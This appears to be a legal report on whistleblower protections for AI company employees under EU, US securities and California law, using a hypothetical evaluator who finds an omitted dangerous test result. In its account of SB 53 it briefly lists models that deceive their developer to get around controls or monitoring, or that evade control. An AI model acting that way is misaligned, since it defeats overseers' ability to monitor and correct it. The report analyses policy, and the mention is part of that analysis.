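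In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), Brigitte Heinisch, a nurse in a Berlin care home, repeatedly told managers that there were too few staff to look after patients properly. Her lawyer then filed a criminal complaint with the authorities against the company, which dismissed her. The court accepted that further internal complaints would not have been effective and found that Germany had violated Article 10. Her earlier warnings helped her case, but under the directive a worker no longer needs to have raised concerns internally before reporting a breach to an authority.

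Luxembourg's courts convicted and fined a PwC employee for giving a journalist tax documents about the accountancy firm's multinational clients. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the Grand Chamber, the most senior panel of the European Court of Human Rights, ruled that the conviction was disproportionate because the public interest in the documents outweighed the harm. Voorhoof (2023), in *Halet v Luxembourg*, explains that the judges refined six criteria from the earlier *Guja* judgment: the channels available, whether the information was authentic, good faith, the public interest, the harm to the employer and the severity of the sanction. They confirmed that reporting internally is in principle best. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Victory for whistleblowers* notes that the court nonetheless accepted going to the media in a case like this one, where the tax arrangements were legal and part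 of the firm's normal business.

The reasoning in *Halet* could help AI workers whose concerns fall outside the directive because they involve no breach of EU law. Releasing a powerful model may be legal and central to the company's business, so managers may see nothing to correct. But an AI company can postpone a release or add safeguards once it understands a danger, and a specialist authority may be willing to listen, so it would be harder to argue that only the press could do anything.

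Convention rights are also hard to rely on when a worker has to decide quickly, because the court weighs all six criteria together and nobody can know the outcome in advance. Guja applied to the court in March 2004 and won in February 2008, receiving €10,000 in compensation and €8,413 for costs.

### Which breaches of the AI Act count

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who report them. A few weeks before that date, the European Union adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They postponed many of the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in recruitment, to December 2027 or August 2028, and a worker cannot easily report a breach of those duties until they apply. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the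 law firm Osborne Clarke, confirms that the amendments did not change Article 87 or its starting date.

The delay does not affect the duties of companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots. These companies must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". Their developers must:

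- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity

An employee could therefore report that a company skipped a required evaluation or, in an example from Koivula and Koch, left a model with inadequate cybersecurity. An employee whose only concern is that the company is developing AI too fast would have no breach to report.

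Protection is less certain for workers who report dangers that arise before a model's release. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the company places it on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the directive protects reports about risks that come only from a company's internal use of a model. This could be a significant gap, because a company may use its strongest models internally for months before it sells them. A worker who expects a breach on release has a stronger claim to protection, because the directive covers breaches that are very likely to occur.

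Koivula and Koch warn that some member states may be slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblowing laws. Article 87 applies without national legislation because it is part of a regulation, but a worker might have to argue this in court if their employer relies on a national list that does not yet include the Act.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a developer can submit reports and documents in any EU language, and can answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. The Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, a separate form open to the wider public, requires identification and contact details, so a worker who uses it by mistake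 could lose their anonymity.

The Commission's whistleblower tool opened more than eight months before Article 87 took effect. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, describes confidentiality as the main safeguard during that period, although existing law sometimes protected workers who reported matters such as product safety or privacy. According to Pingen, the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days, tells the reporter within 14 working days whether it is competent to handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

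Article 6(4) of the directive gives workers who report to a relevant EU body the same protection as those who report to a national authority. A worker can therefore go straight to the AI Office without telling the company. This is the main practical difference from the UK, where the AI Security Institute has comparable expertise but is not a prescribed person.

A report to the AI Office may be less useful as a first step towards public disclosure, because Article 15(1)(a) requires an external report and the directive defines external reporting as reporting to a *national* authority. A court might treat a report to the AI Office as equivalent, but a worker who may later want to go public could avoid that uncertainty by also reporting to the national authority.

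The AI Office's whistleblowing channel accepts some reports that the directive does not cover. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) quotes the Commission as welcoming information about activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, as well as possible breaches of the Act. AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies and advised on the channel's policies, also notes that people outside the EU can use the channel but do not gain EU protection against retaliation. A safety tester in California could report to the AI Office, but would have to rely on staying anonymous or, if the company found out, on American law.

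After the AI Office receives a report, the Commission can demand documents from a developer, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and ask the company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission could not use these powers over general-purpose models until August 2026, so there is little evidence of how quickly a whistleblower's report leads to action.

### The evaluator case under EU law

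Suppose the law of an EU member state governs the evaluator's employment contract and the company plans to release the model in the EU. The evaluator first needs to connect the missing result to a legal duty. The company may not have breached the AI Act if it left the result out of a public safety report but recorded it properly in its technical documentation and dealt with the danger. The case is stronger if the company also left the result out of that documentation, or is about to release a model with systemic risk without assessing the capability. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have agreed to send the AI Office a report on such models. Leaving the result out of that report would be good evidence of a breach, although the code is not binding.

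The release is three weeks away, but the evaluator can report a breach that is very likely to occur. They can go directly to the AI Office, and the company may not retaliate even if the evaluator was reasonably mistaken. Telling the company on the same day would not reduce their legal protection and might get the report corrected sooner, but it would reveal their identity unless the company has an anonymous channel. The evaluator might prefer to contact the AI Office first if there are signs that managers would alter the test records.

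This route may take too long. Three weeks contain 15 working days, and the AI Office can take 14 of them to decide whether it is the right body to handle the report. The evaluator should therefore explain the release date and the missing result at the top of the report. Even a quick response might not stop the release, because the Act mostly doesn't cover testing and development before a model reaches the market. The AI Office could contact the company informally, but its powers to restrict or withdraw the model would be clearer after release.

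The evaluator cannot complete the ordinary route to public disclosure in three weeks unless a court accepts that the reasonable time for a response was unusually short. To go to a newspaper before the release, the evaluator would therefore have to rely on an exception. If the result suggests that the model could help someone cause mass casualties, the evaluator may have reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is imminent. The argument is stronger if the company plans to publish the model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it works, because nobody can recall them once others have copied them. Damage is easier to prevent if the company keeps the model on its own servers, since it can add safeguards or withdraw access later.

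Whichever exception applies, the evaluator should disclose only what is necessary to reveal the breach. A newspaper can report that the company omitted a dangerous result without printing the instructions that produced it.

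## Why does Dodd-Frank protect reports to the SEC but not reports to the employer?

Congress defined "whistleblower" in the Dodd-Frank Act in a way that leaves out employees who report only to their employer. This is almost the reverse of a rule that requires employees to report internally first. The SEC's rules still encourage internal reporting by allowing larger rewards for people who used their company's internal channels.

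The scheme covers only violations of securities law. An AI employee worried about a dangerous model can use it only if the company has also misled investors or broken some other securities rule.

### What section 21F provides

Dodd-Frank added section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The section defines a whistleblower as an individual who gives the SEC information about a violation of the securities laws, in a manner the SEC has set by rule.

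The section gives whistleblowers two benefits, the first of which is a financial award. If someone voluntarily provides original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with more than $1 million in sanctions, the SEC must pay them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. The information must come from the person's own knowledge or analysis, and the SEC must not already have it from another source. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer, but must identify themselves to the SEC before it pays them.

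The second benefit is a claim for retaliation. An employer may not dismiss, demote, threaten, harass or otherwise discriminate against a whistleblower for:

1. giving information to the SEC
2. helping with an SEC investigation or court case based on that information
3. making disclosures that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and certain other laws require or protect

An employee can bring this claim without qualifying for an award. Section 21F does not require employees to tell their employer before going to the SEC.

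The ban on retaliation applies only to a "whistleblower", and the definition requires a report to the SEC. The third item caused years of litigation because it seems to cover internal reports too, since Sarbanes-Oxley protects them.

### Digital Realty v. Somers

Paul Somers worked for Digital Realty Trust, a real estate company that owns data centres. He told senior managers that his supervisor had eliminated internal controls in violation of Sarbanes-Oxley. According to a district court order in *Somers v. Digital Realty Trust Inc et al*, his allegations included hidden cost overruns of $7 million on a development in Hong Kong. The company fired him on 9 April 2014. He had not reported his concerns to the SEC or any other outside authority.

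Somers sued under Dodd-Frank seven months later, after missing the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. His case relied partly on a 2011 SEC rule. As Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Whistleblower Anti-Retaliation Protections* (2018) explains, the rule required a report to the SEC for an award but not for protection against retaliation. In 2015 the SEC confirmed that it meant to protect people who reported only internally.

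Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the statute allowed this. The Fifth Circuit held in 2013 that the definition excluded people who had told only a supervisor. The Second Circuit accepted the SEC's rule in 2015, partly because some lawyers and auditors have to report internally before they can go to the SEC. The Ninth Circuit then ruled for Somers.

On 21 February 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that when a statute defines a term, courts must follow the definition. Congress had also shown that it could write a broader rule, because another part of Dodd-Frank protects employees who report consumer finance violations without requiring them to tell the government. Ginsburg thought the purpose of section 21F supported the same reading, because Congress passed it to get information to the SEC, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley was meant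 to break a corporate "code of silence", including inside companies.

Somers and the US government, which supported him, argued that this reading would leave the third item with little effect. The Court answered that the item would cover fewer people but would still matter, according to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis*. Ginsburg acknowledged that the reading "undoubtedly shields fewer individuals from retaliation than the alternative", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court, 9-0, Denies Bid to Expand Whistleblower Protections* (2018). Because the Court found the statute clear, it did not defer to the SEC's rule.

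The two concurring opinions were about how to interpret statutes, and neither would have changed the result. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch, objected to Ginsburg's use of a Senate report as evidence of what Congress intended. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Stephen Breyer, defended the use of such reports even when a statute's meaning is clear.

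### Employees who report to both

Under the ruling, Dodd-Frank still protects an employee who reports to both the SEC and the employer, even if the employer retaliates only because of the internal report. The law firm Outten & Golden points out that the employer doesn't have to know about the SEC report. This matters because companies often won't know about it, since the SEC must keep whistleblowers' identities confidential.

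Protection under Dodd-Frank therefore depends on the order of events. If an employee writes to the SEC on Monday and to a manager on Tuesday, and the company fires them on Wednesday, they have a claim. They would have no claim if they had told only the manager before the company fired them. The Court applied the same reasoning to lawyers and auditors, whom Dodd-Frank protects only if they report to the SEC before the retaliation.

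The Court did not decide whether Dodd-Frank protects an employee who reports one problem to the SEC and later loses their job for raising an unrelated problem internally. The SEC addressed this in 2020 by amending its rule to require that the internal report relate to the subject of the SEC report. The amended rule also requires employees to contact the SEC in writing before the retaliation, so a phone call to SEC staff is not enough.

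### The Sarbanes-Oxley claim

Employees who report only internally may still have a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects reports to a supervisor, anyone at the company with authority to investigate, a federal agency or a member of Congress. But that claim is usually harder to bring and worth less than one under Dodd-Frank.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Is an internal report enough? | Yes | No, the employee must also have reported to the SEC |
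| Deadline | 180 days from the retaliation, or from when the employee learned of it | Six years from the retaliation, or three years from when the employee knew or should have known the key facts, and never more than ten years |
| Where the claim starts | Department of Labor, with a move to federal court possible if it has not decided within 180 days | Federal court |
| Lost pay | Back pay with interest | Double back pay with interest |
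| Other remedies | Reinstatement, legal costs and special damages, which can include emotional harm | Reinstatement and legal costs |

Dodd-Frank is weaker than Sarbanes-Oxley in some respects. Its text does not expressly provide for special damages, which could matter to someone who found a new job quickly but whose reputation was seriously damaged. Courts have also let employers send Dodd-Frank claims to private arbitration when the employee had signed an arbitration agreement, but Congress banned such agreements for Sarbanes-Oxley claims.

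For AI workers, the bigger difference is which employers each law covers. Sarbanes-Oxley applies mainly to companies with publicly traded securities, their subsidiaries and some of their contractors, while section 21F's ban on retaliation applies to any employer. An employee of Alphabet, the listed company that owns Google DeepMind, could bring a Sarbanes-Oxley claim if punished for telling a manager that the company was deceiving investors. An employee of a privately held AI company punished for the same thing might have no claim under either law unless they had also told the SEC.

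Neither law protects an employee who goes to a newspaper instead. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit ruled against two Boeing auditors who lost their jobs after giving a reporter information about the company's internal controls. Sarbanes-Oxley lists the people who can receive a protected report, and journalists are not among them.

### An incentive to contact the SEC early

After *Digital Realty*, an employee has a legal reason to contact the SEC before telling a manager, or at least at the same time. The government had warned the Court that the narrow reading would "eviscerate the incentive for internal reporting". The law firm Paul, Weiss thought the ruling might weaken companies' compliance programmes, but was unsure how much behaviour would change, since other laws still protected internal reports.

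Many employees do not think about legal strategy when they first notice a problem. About 80% of the people who received SEC awards in 2016 had reported internally first, according to figures cited in the opinion. But that was before the ruling, when the SEC still told employees that internal reports had the same protection as reports to the agency.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, supported the narrow reading. *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (Vanatko, 2018) explains that the Chamber and its allies expected a broader definition of "whistleblower" to produce more expensive lawsuits and let employees avoid the procedures in Sarbanes-Oxley. But the Supreme Court's ruling also gave employees a reason to bypass their employers, which business groups had tried to prevent seven years earlier.

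### The 2011 dispute over mandatory internal reporting

Section 21F left the SEC to write detailed rules for the award programme. The Chamber and other business groups asked the SEC to make internal reporting a condition of an award. They argued that companies had spent heavily on compliance systems after Sarbanes-Oxley, and that employees would ignore those systems if the government offered them large sums to report externally. Companies would then lose the chance to stop a violation early, they said, and the SEC would have to sort through complaints that a compliance office could have resolved.

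Whistleblowers' lawyers and advocates replied by warning of retaliation and concealment, much as campaigners later did in the EU. They added that some companies had no adequate internal reporting system.

In *Securities Whistleblower Incentives and Protections*, the SEC (2011) published final rules that did not require employees to report internally. The commissioners approved the rules by three votes to two. The majority chose to reward internal reporting instead, while the dissenters thought the incentives were too weak to protect companies' compliance systems. A House bill introduced that year would have made internal reporting a general condition for awards, but Congress did not pass it.

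The business groups asked for a condition on awards, which is milder than the internal-first rule the EU considered. An employee who ignored the condition would have lost a possible payment but could still have sued for retaliation.

### How the SEC rewards internal reporting

The most important incentive is a 120-day "look-back". If an employee reports internally and then gives the SEC the same information within 120 days, the SEC treats the information as if it had arrived on the date of the internal report. Suppose an employee tells the compliance office on day 1, a colleague tells the SEC on day 30, and the first employee contacts the SEC on day 100. The first employee still counts as having reported before the colleague, which matters because the SEC generally pays for information it does not already have.

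The employee can also get credit for what the company finds. If an internal report leads to an investigation and the company gives the results to the SEC, the SEC attributes all of that information to the employee, as long as the employee also reported to the SEC within the 120 days. A vague internal warning could therefore lead to a large award if the company investigates thoroughly.

Internal reporting can also affect the size of an award. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists factors that may increase the award percentage, including participation in internal reporting systems, the significance of the information, and the whistleblower's help. Interfering with an internal system can reduce the percentage, but the SEC reduced no awards for that reason in fiscal year 2025. It did reduce eight awards because the whistleblowers had waited too long to report.

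In smaller cases, reporting internally may not increase a whistleblower's award, because the award may already be at the maximum. Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30% if the SEC does not expect the maximum award to exceed $5 million and the whistleblower has done nothing that would count against them.

The look-back preserves an employee's claim to an award but doesn't protect them from retaliation. If the employee in the example lost their job on day 50, a later report to the SEC would still count from the date of the internal report, but it would come too late for a Dodd-Frank claim over the dismissal. Employees can avoid this problem by reporting to the SEC and the company on the same day, and the SEC will still give them credit for the internal report. The rules therefore give employees little reason to wait for the company's answer before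 going to the SEC.

### The 120-day wait for compliance staff and auditors

The rules are stricter for people whose job is to find or handle violations. The stricter rules cover employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit, outside firms that companies hire for that work or to investigate possible violations, and employees of public accounting firms. They also cover directors and officers who learn of a problem from someone else or through the company's compliance process.

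These people generally cannot receive an award until 120 days after they gave the information to the audit committee, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or their supervisor. If those people already knew, the 120 days run from when the whistleblower learned of the problem. The wait does not apply if the whistleblower reasonably believes that:

- a report to the SEC is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial harm to the company or investors, or
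- the company is acting in a way that will impede an investigation.

For this group, the wait works as a limited internal-first rule, although only the award depends on it. A compliance officer who goes to the SEC on the first day can still sue if the company retaliates. The SEC treats these staff differently because companies rely on them to fix problems, and it did not want them to profit from taking every discovery straight to the government.

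Two early awards show how the rule works. In 2014 the SEC paid more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties who reported a problem internally, then went to the SEC when the company took no action within 120 days. In 2015 it paid about $1.5 million to a compliance officer who qualified under the exception for substantial financial harm.

It is unclear whether the wait would apply to AI safety staff. Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities is probably doing research or engineering, even if others use the results to check whether the company is following its policies. An employee who mainly audits compliance with those policies is more likely to fall under the rule. The exception for substantial harm would help such an employee only if investors or the company faced a financial loss, because physical danger to the public is not enough on its own.

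### Agreements that impede reports

Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in the same 2011 rulemaking, forbids anyone from impeding a person's contact with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. The ban covers enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such contact. The SEC can penalise a company for the wording of an agreement even if the company never tried to enforce it.

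The SEC brought the first case in 2015 against the engineering company KBR, which had required witnesses in some internal investigations to sign a statement that they could face discipline for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of nobody the statement had stopped from reporting to it, but KBR paid $130,000 to settle. In 2023 the privately held energy company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing employees give up any SEC whistleblower award. That case showed that the rule covers private companies, which then included most of the leading AI start-ups.

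In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. The complaint alleged that the agreements:

- had non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC
- required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
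- made employees waive their right to whistleblower awards

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI, fine it for each improper agreement and make it tell current and former employees about their rights. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The complaint appears to have led to no public penalty, but the SEC often ends investigations without announcing them, so the lack of a penalty doesn't settle whether the agreements broke the rule.

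Even a successful complaint would have had a narrow effect, because Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. It does not give employees a right to discuss a model's dangers with a safety agency, an independent expert or the press, which the signatories of *A Right to Warn* wanted.

### When an AI danger is a securities violation

A company may commit securities fraud if it makes a false or misleading statement about a dangerous model and the statement would matter to a reasonable investor. Releasing the model does not by itself violate securities law. Private companies can commit securities fraud too, because they sell shares to investors and often to their own employees.

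An employee would therefore need to connect the danger to something the company told investors. If the company said its tests had found no significant risk that a model could help someone build biological weapons, when they had in fact found one, the employee would have a plausible case. It is harder to challenge a company for saying nothing. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that private investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the part of the SEC's main antifraud rule that covers misleading statements, though they can sue over a half-truth, meaning a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out.

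The SEC has brought cases over false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over exaggerated claims about their use of it. Neither case was about model safety, and both penalties were well below the $1 million needed for a whistleblower award.

### The programme in 2026

The SEC issued 65 whistleblower awards worth more than $158 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*), up from 48 awards worth about $60 million the year before. According to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided that quarter.

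Future awards may be smaller because they depend on the money the SEC collects, and the SEC is bringing fewer cases. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) puts the year's total at 348 enforcement actions and about $1.1 billion in monetary relief, both lower than the year before. Actions against public companies fell by 71%, according to Randall's *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (2026). Awards often come years after the original report, so the payments in 2026 are a poor guide to what someone who reports now can expect.

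The odds of receiving any award are also low. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, although two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. Even a successful case does not guarantee payment. One whistleblower that year saved the staff significant time but received nothing because the SEC had not collected any money from the defendant when it decided the claim. For most AI employees, the retaliation claim is a better reason to contact the SEC than a possible award.

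### The evaluator case under securities law

Suppose the evaluator works in the United States. The missing test result matters under section 21F only if it relates to a possible securities violation. The evaluator should compare the safety report with what the company has told investors, for example in public filings or share sale documents. If the company has cited the report as evidence that the model is safe, leaving out the result could make that statement misleading. If nobody has used the report to reassure investors, and the result would not affect the company's value, the evaluator probably has no protection under Dodd-Frank.

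If there is a connection to investors, the evaluator has good reason to send the SEC a written report before reporting to a manager, even if only an hour before. The evaluator would then have a Dodd-Frank claim if the company retaliated over either report. The SEC report should identify the statement to investors, the missing result and the reason to think investors would care. A report that describes only the danger to the public might not count as information about a securities violation.

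If the evaluator tells only the company, protection depends on whether the company is publicly listed. At a listed company, Sarbanes-Oxley would probably cover an internal report that the company was misleading shareholders, but might not cover one that mentioned only safety. At a private company, the evaluator might have no claim under either Sarbanes-Oxley or Dodd-Frank.

The SEC is unlikely to fix the problem in three weeks. It has no general power to block the release of an unsafe model, and its investigations usually take much longer. The company could correct the safety report or postpone the release within days, so the evaluator still needs to raise the concern internally. Contacting the SEC first is useful mainly because it makes the internal report less risky.

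## What do laws and bills written for AI companies say about the order of reporting?

California's SB 53 lets employees of AI companies choose whether to tell the company or the authorities first, and the main federal bill would do the same nationwide. Neither protects an employee who goes to the press. New York generally requires employees to tell their employer first, but under a general whistleblower law rather than the state's new AI law.

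### Whom SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its whistleblower rules, in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state's Labor Code, apply to frontier developers. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

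The new rules protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An incident falls into this category if:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property damage
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured
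- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many employees this definition includes. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) writes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide. An engineer on a product team who discovers a danger by chance may not be covered.

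Other employees can rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. It protects employees in any industry who report a violation of the law to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. They are therefore protected if they report that a company has broken SB 53, but not if they warn of a danger that doesn't involve a violation of the law. LawAI points out that neither set of rules covers contractors.

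### What covered employees can report

Covered employees can report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Nobody needs to have broken a law. But the risk must be a foreseeable and material one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of three ways:

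- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

An employee may find it very hard to judge whether a new kind of risk meets this test. LawAI notes that a danger to 49 people would not be enough, whereas New York's general law covers significant harm to even one person. A model that could kill hundreds of people in separate incidents might not count. A model that helped a hacker carry out an enormous cyberattack would not count, because a human would be directing the attack.

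Covered employees can also report the developer's violations of SB 53's transparency rules. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Frontier developers of any size may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

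SB 53 protects employees who report that a large developer has broken its own safety policy, an approach that Bullock and Arnold criticised. It separately protects reports of danger, so a company weakening its policy matters less, at least for risks large enough to qualify.

SB 53's wording is less helpful to someone who expects a violation that has not happened yet. It refers to a developer that "has violated" the rules, while the EU directive also covers breaches that are very likely to occur. A Californian employee who learns of a plan to publish a misleading report may therefore have to show that the model itself is dangerous.

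### The choice between the company and the authorities

Under section 1107.1, a covered employee can report to:

- California's Attorney General, including through an existing whistleblower hotline
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The law does not put these recipients in any order. An employee can go straight to the Attorney General, or tell only a manager, and still have a claim if the company retaliates. By contrast, the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* that Dodd-Frank's anti-retaliation provision protects only employees who have reported to the SEC.

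An employee's protection still depends on whom they tell. An employee who warns a company lawyer about a lawful danger might not be protected if the lawyer is neither a covered employee nor a person with authority over them. The list also omits the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives companies' reports of critical safety incidents. Employees can report violations of the law to that office under section 1102.5, but not lawful dangers. SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress.

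Journalists and the general public are not on the list, so SB 53 does not expressly protect public disclosure, even when a danger is imminent. The law bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent covered employees from making the listed disclosures, but it does not bar contracts that stop employees from talking to a newspaper.

Reports to the Attorney General are also exempt from public records requests. The Attorney General can share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

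Employees may be free to go to the authorities, but the authorities may have little power to act. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation of the transparency rules. But according to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

There are no official figures yet on how employees have used this choice. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed.

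### The anonymous internal channel

A large frontier developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

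These rules make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a concern. They also require more frequent updates than the EU directive, which gives a company up to three months to respond. But SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an investigation or fixing the problem. A report that arrives just after a quarterly update could take almost three months to reach the directors, unless the company sends it to them sooner.

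LawAI expects that companies could often work out who made an anonymous report, especially if they open the channel only to covered employees, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid them from trying. The law also does not explain what makes a process "reasonable". LawAI is concerned that employees might avoid a channel run by in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who could be the subject of a complaint.

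An employee does not have to use the channel, or wait for an update, before contacting the Attorney General. The channel makes internal reporting more attractive, but protection does not depend on using it.

### Good faith and reasonable cause

Covered employees can use the anonymous channel if they believe "in good faith" that their information indicates a danger or a violation. A retaliation claim requires "reasonable cause to believe" this. Good faith depends mainly on whether the employee is honest, while reasonable cause also depends on whether the facts support the belief.

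Suppose a covered employee hears from a colleague that a model gave detailed help with a biological weapon. The employee has not seen the results but sincerely believes the story and reports it through the anonymous channel. If the company identifies and dismisses the employee, a court might find that a second-hand account was not reasonable cause. LawAI points out that the employee would then have no claim under section 1107.1, despite having used the channel as the law allows.

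This is a problem for a system meant to catch dangers early, because people with incomplete evidence often most need someone inside the company to check it. California could solve this by protecting anyone entitled to use the channel. Until then, before making a report, an employee should record what they saw, which test produced it and why it worried them. If they have only a suspicion, they should not assume that access to the channel protects them from retaliation.

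If an employee with reasonable cause shows in court that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. Reporting anonymously could make the employee's part harder to prove, because the company may deny knowing who made the report.

A court can also grant a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal. It could matter more to an employee than the fine for retaliation, which LawAI puts at up to $10,000 per violation, a trivial amount for a large frontier developer.

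### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group of cosponsors introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum size for the model or the company and does not limit protection to staff with safety responsibilities.

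The bill covers reports about:

- a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology
- a violation of federal law related to AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

Workers only need to reasonably believe that the conduct falls into one of these categories. They could report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General, or a member or committee of Congress. They could instead tell a supervisor, or someone else at their employer who they reasonably believe has authority to deal with it. The bill lists internal and external reports separately, protects both, and doesn't require workers to make one before the other. It has no provision for reporting to the public.

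The bill's wording about danger could still give employers an argument that workers must report internally first. Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill as protecting disclosures of a danger, but its text refers to a *failure to respond* to one. An employer could argue that it had not failed to respond to a danger nobody had told it about. That argument would be weak if the company's own tests had revealed the danger, and the worker would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

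Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) that the bill could also fail to protect two groups: employees who report violations of state AI law, and outside evaluators. Someone who reports only that a company has broken SB 53 would have to rely on Californian law. For internal reports, the bill protects those made within the reporter's own employer, so it would not cover a tester at an outside evaluation firm who reports a concern to the AI company.

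As under Sarbanes-Oxley, a worker who suffers retaliation would have to complain to the Department of Labor first, and could go to federal court if there was no final decision after 180 days. A worker who won would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The employer could not use an arbitration agreement to keep the case out of court.

Sayidali and colleagues want the bill to state that taking away equity counts as retaliation. Employees of private AI companies often depend on company-controlled sales to turn their shares into cash, and a court might consider the value of those shares too speculative. As written, the bill would only stop silencing agreements from overriding a whistleblower's rights. Sayidali and colleagues also want it to penalize companies that impose such agreements, as the SEC does under Rule 21F-17.

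### From S. 1792 to the FRONTIER Act

S. 1792 was still in its first Senate committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, so the protections are not yet law.

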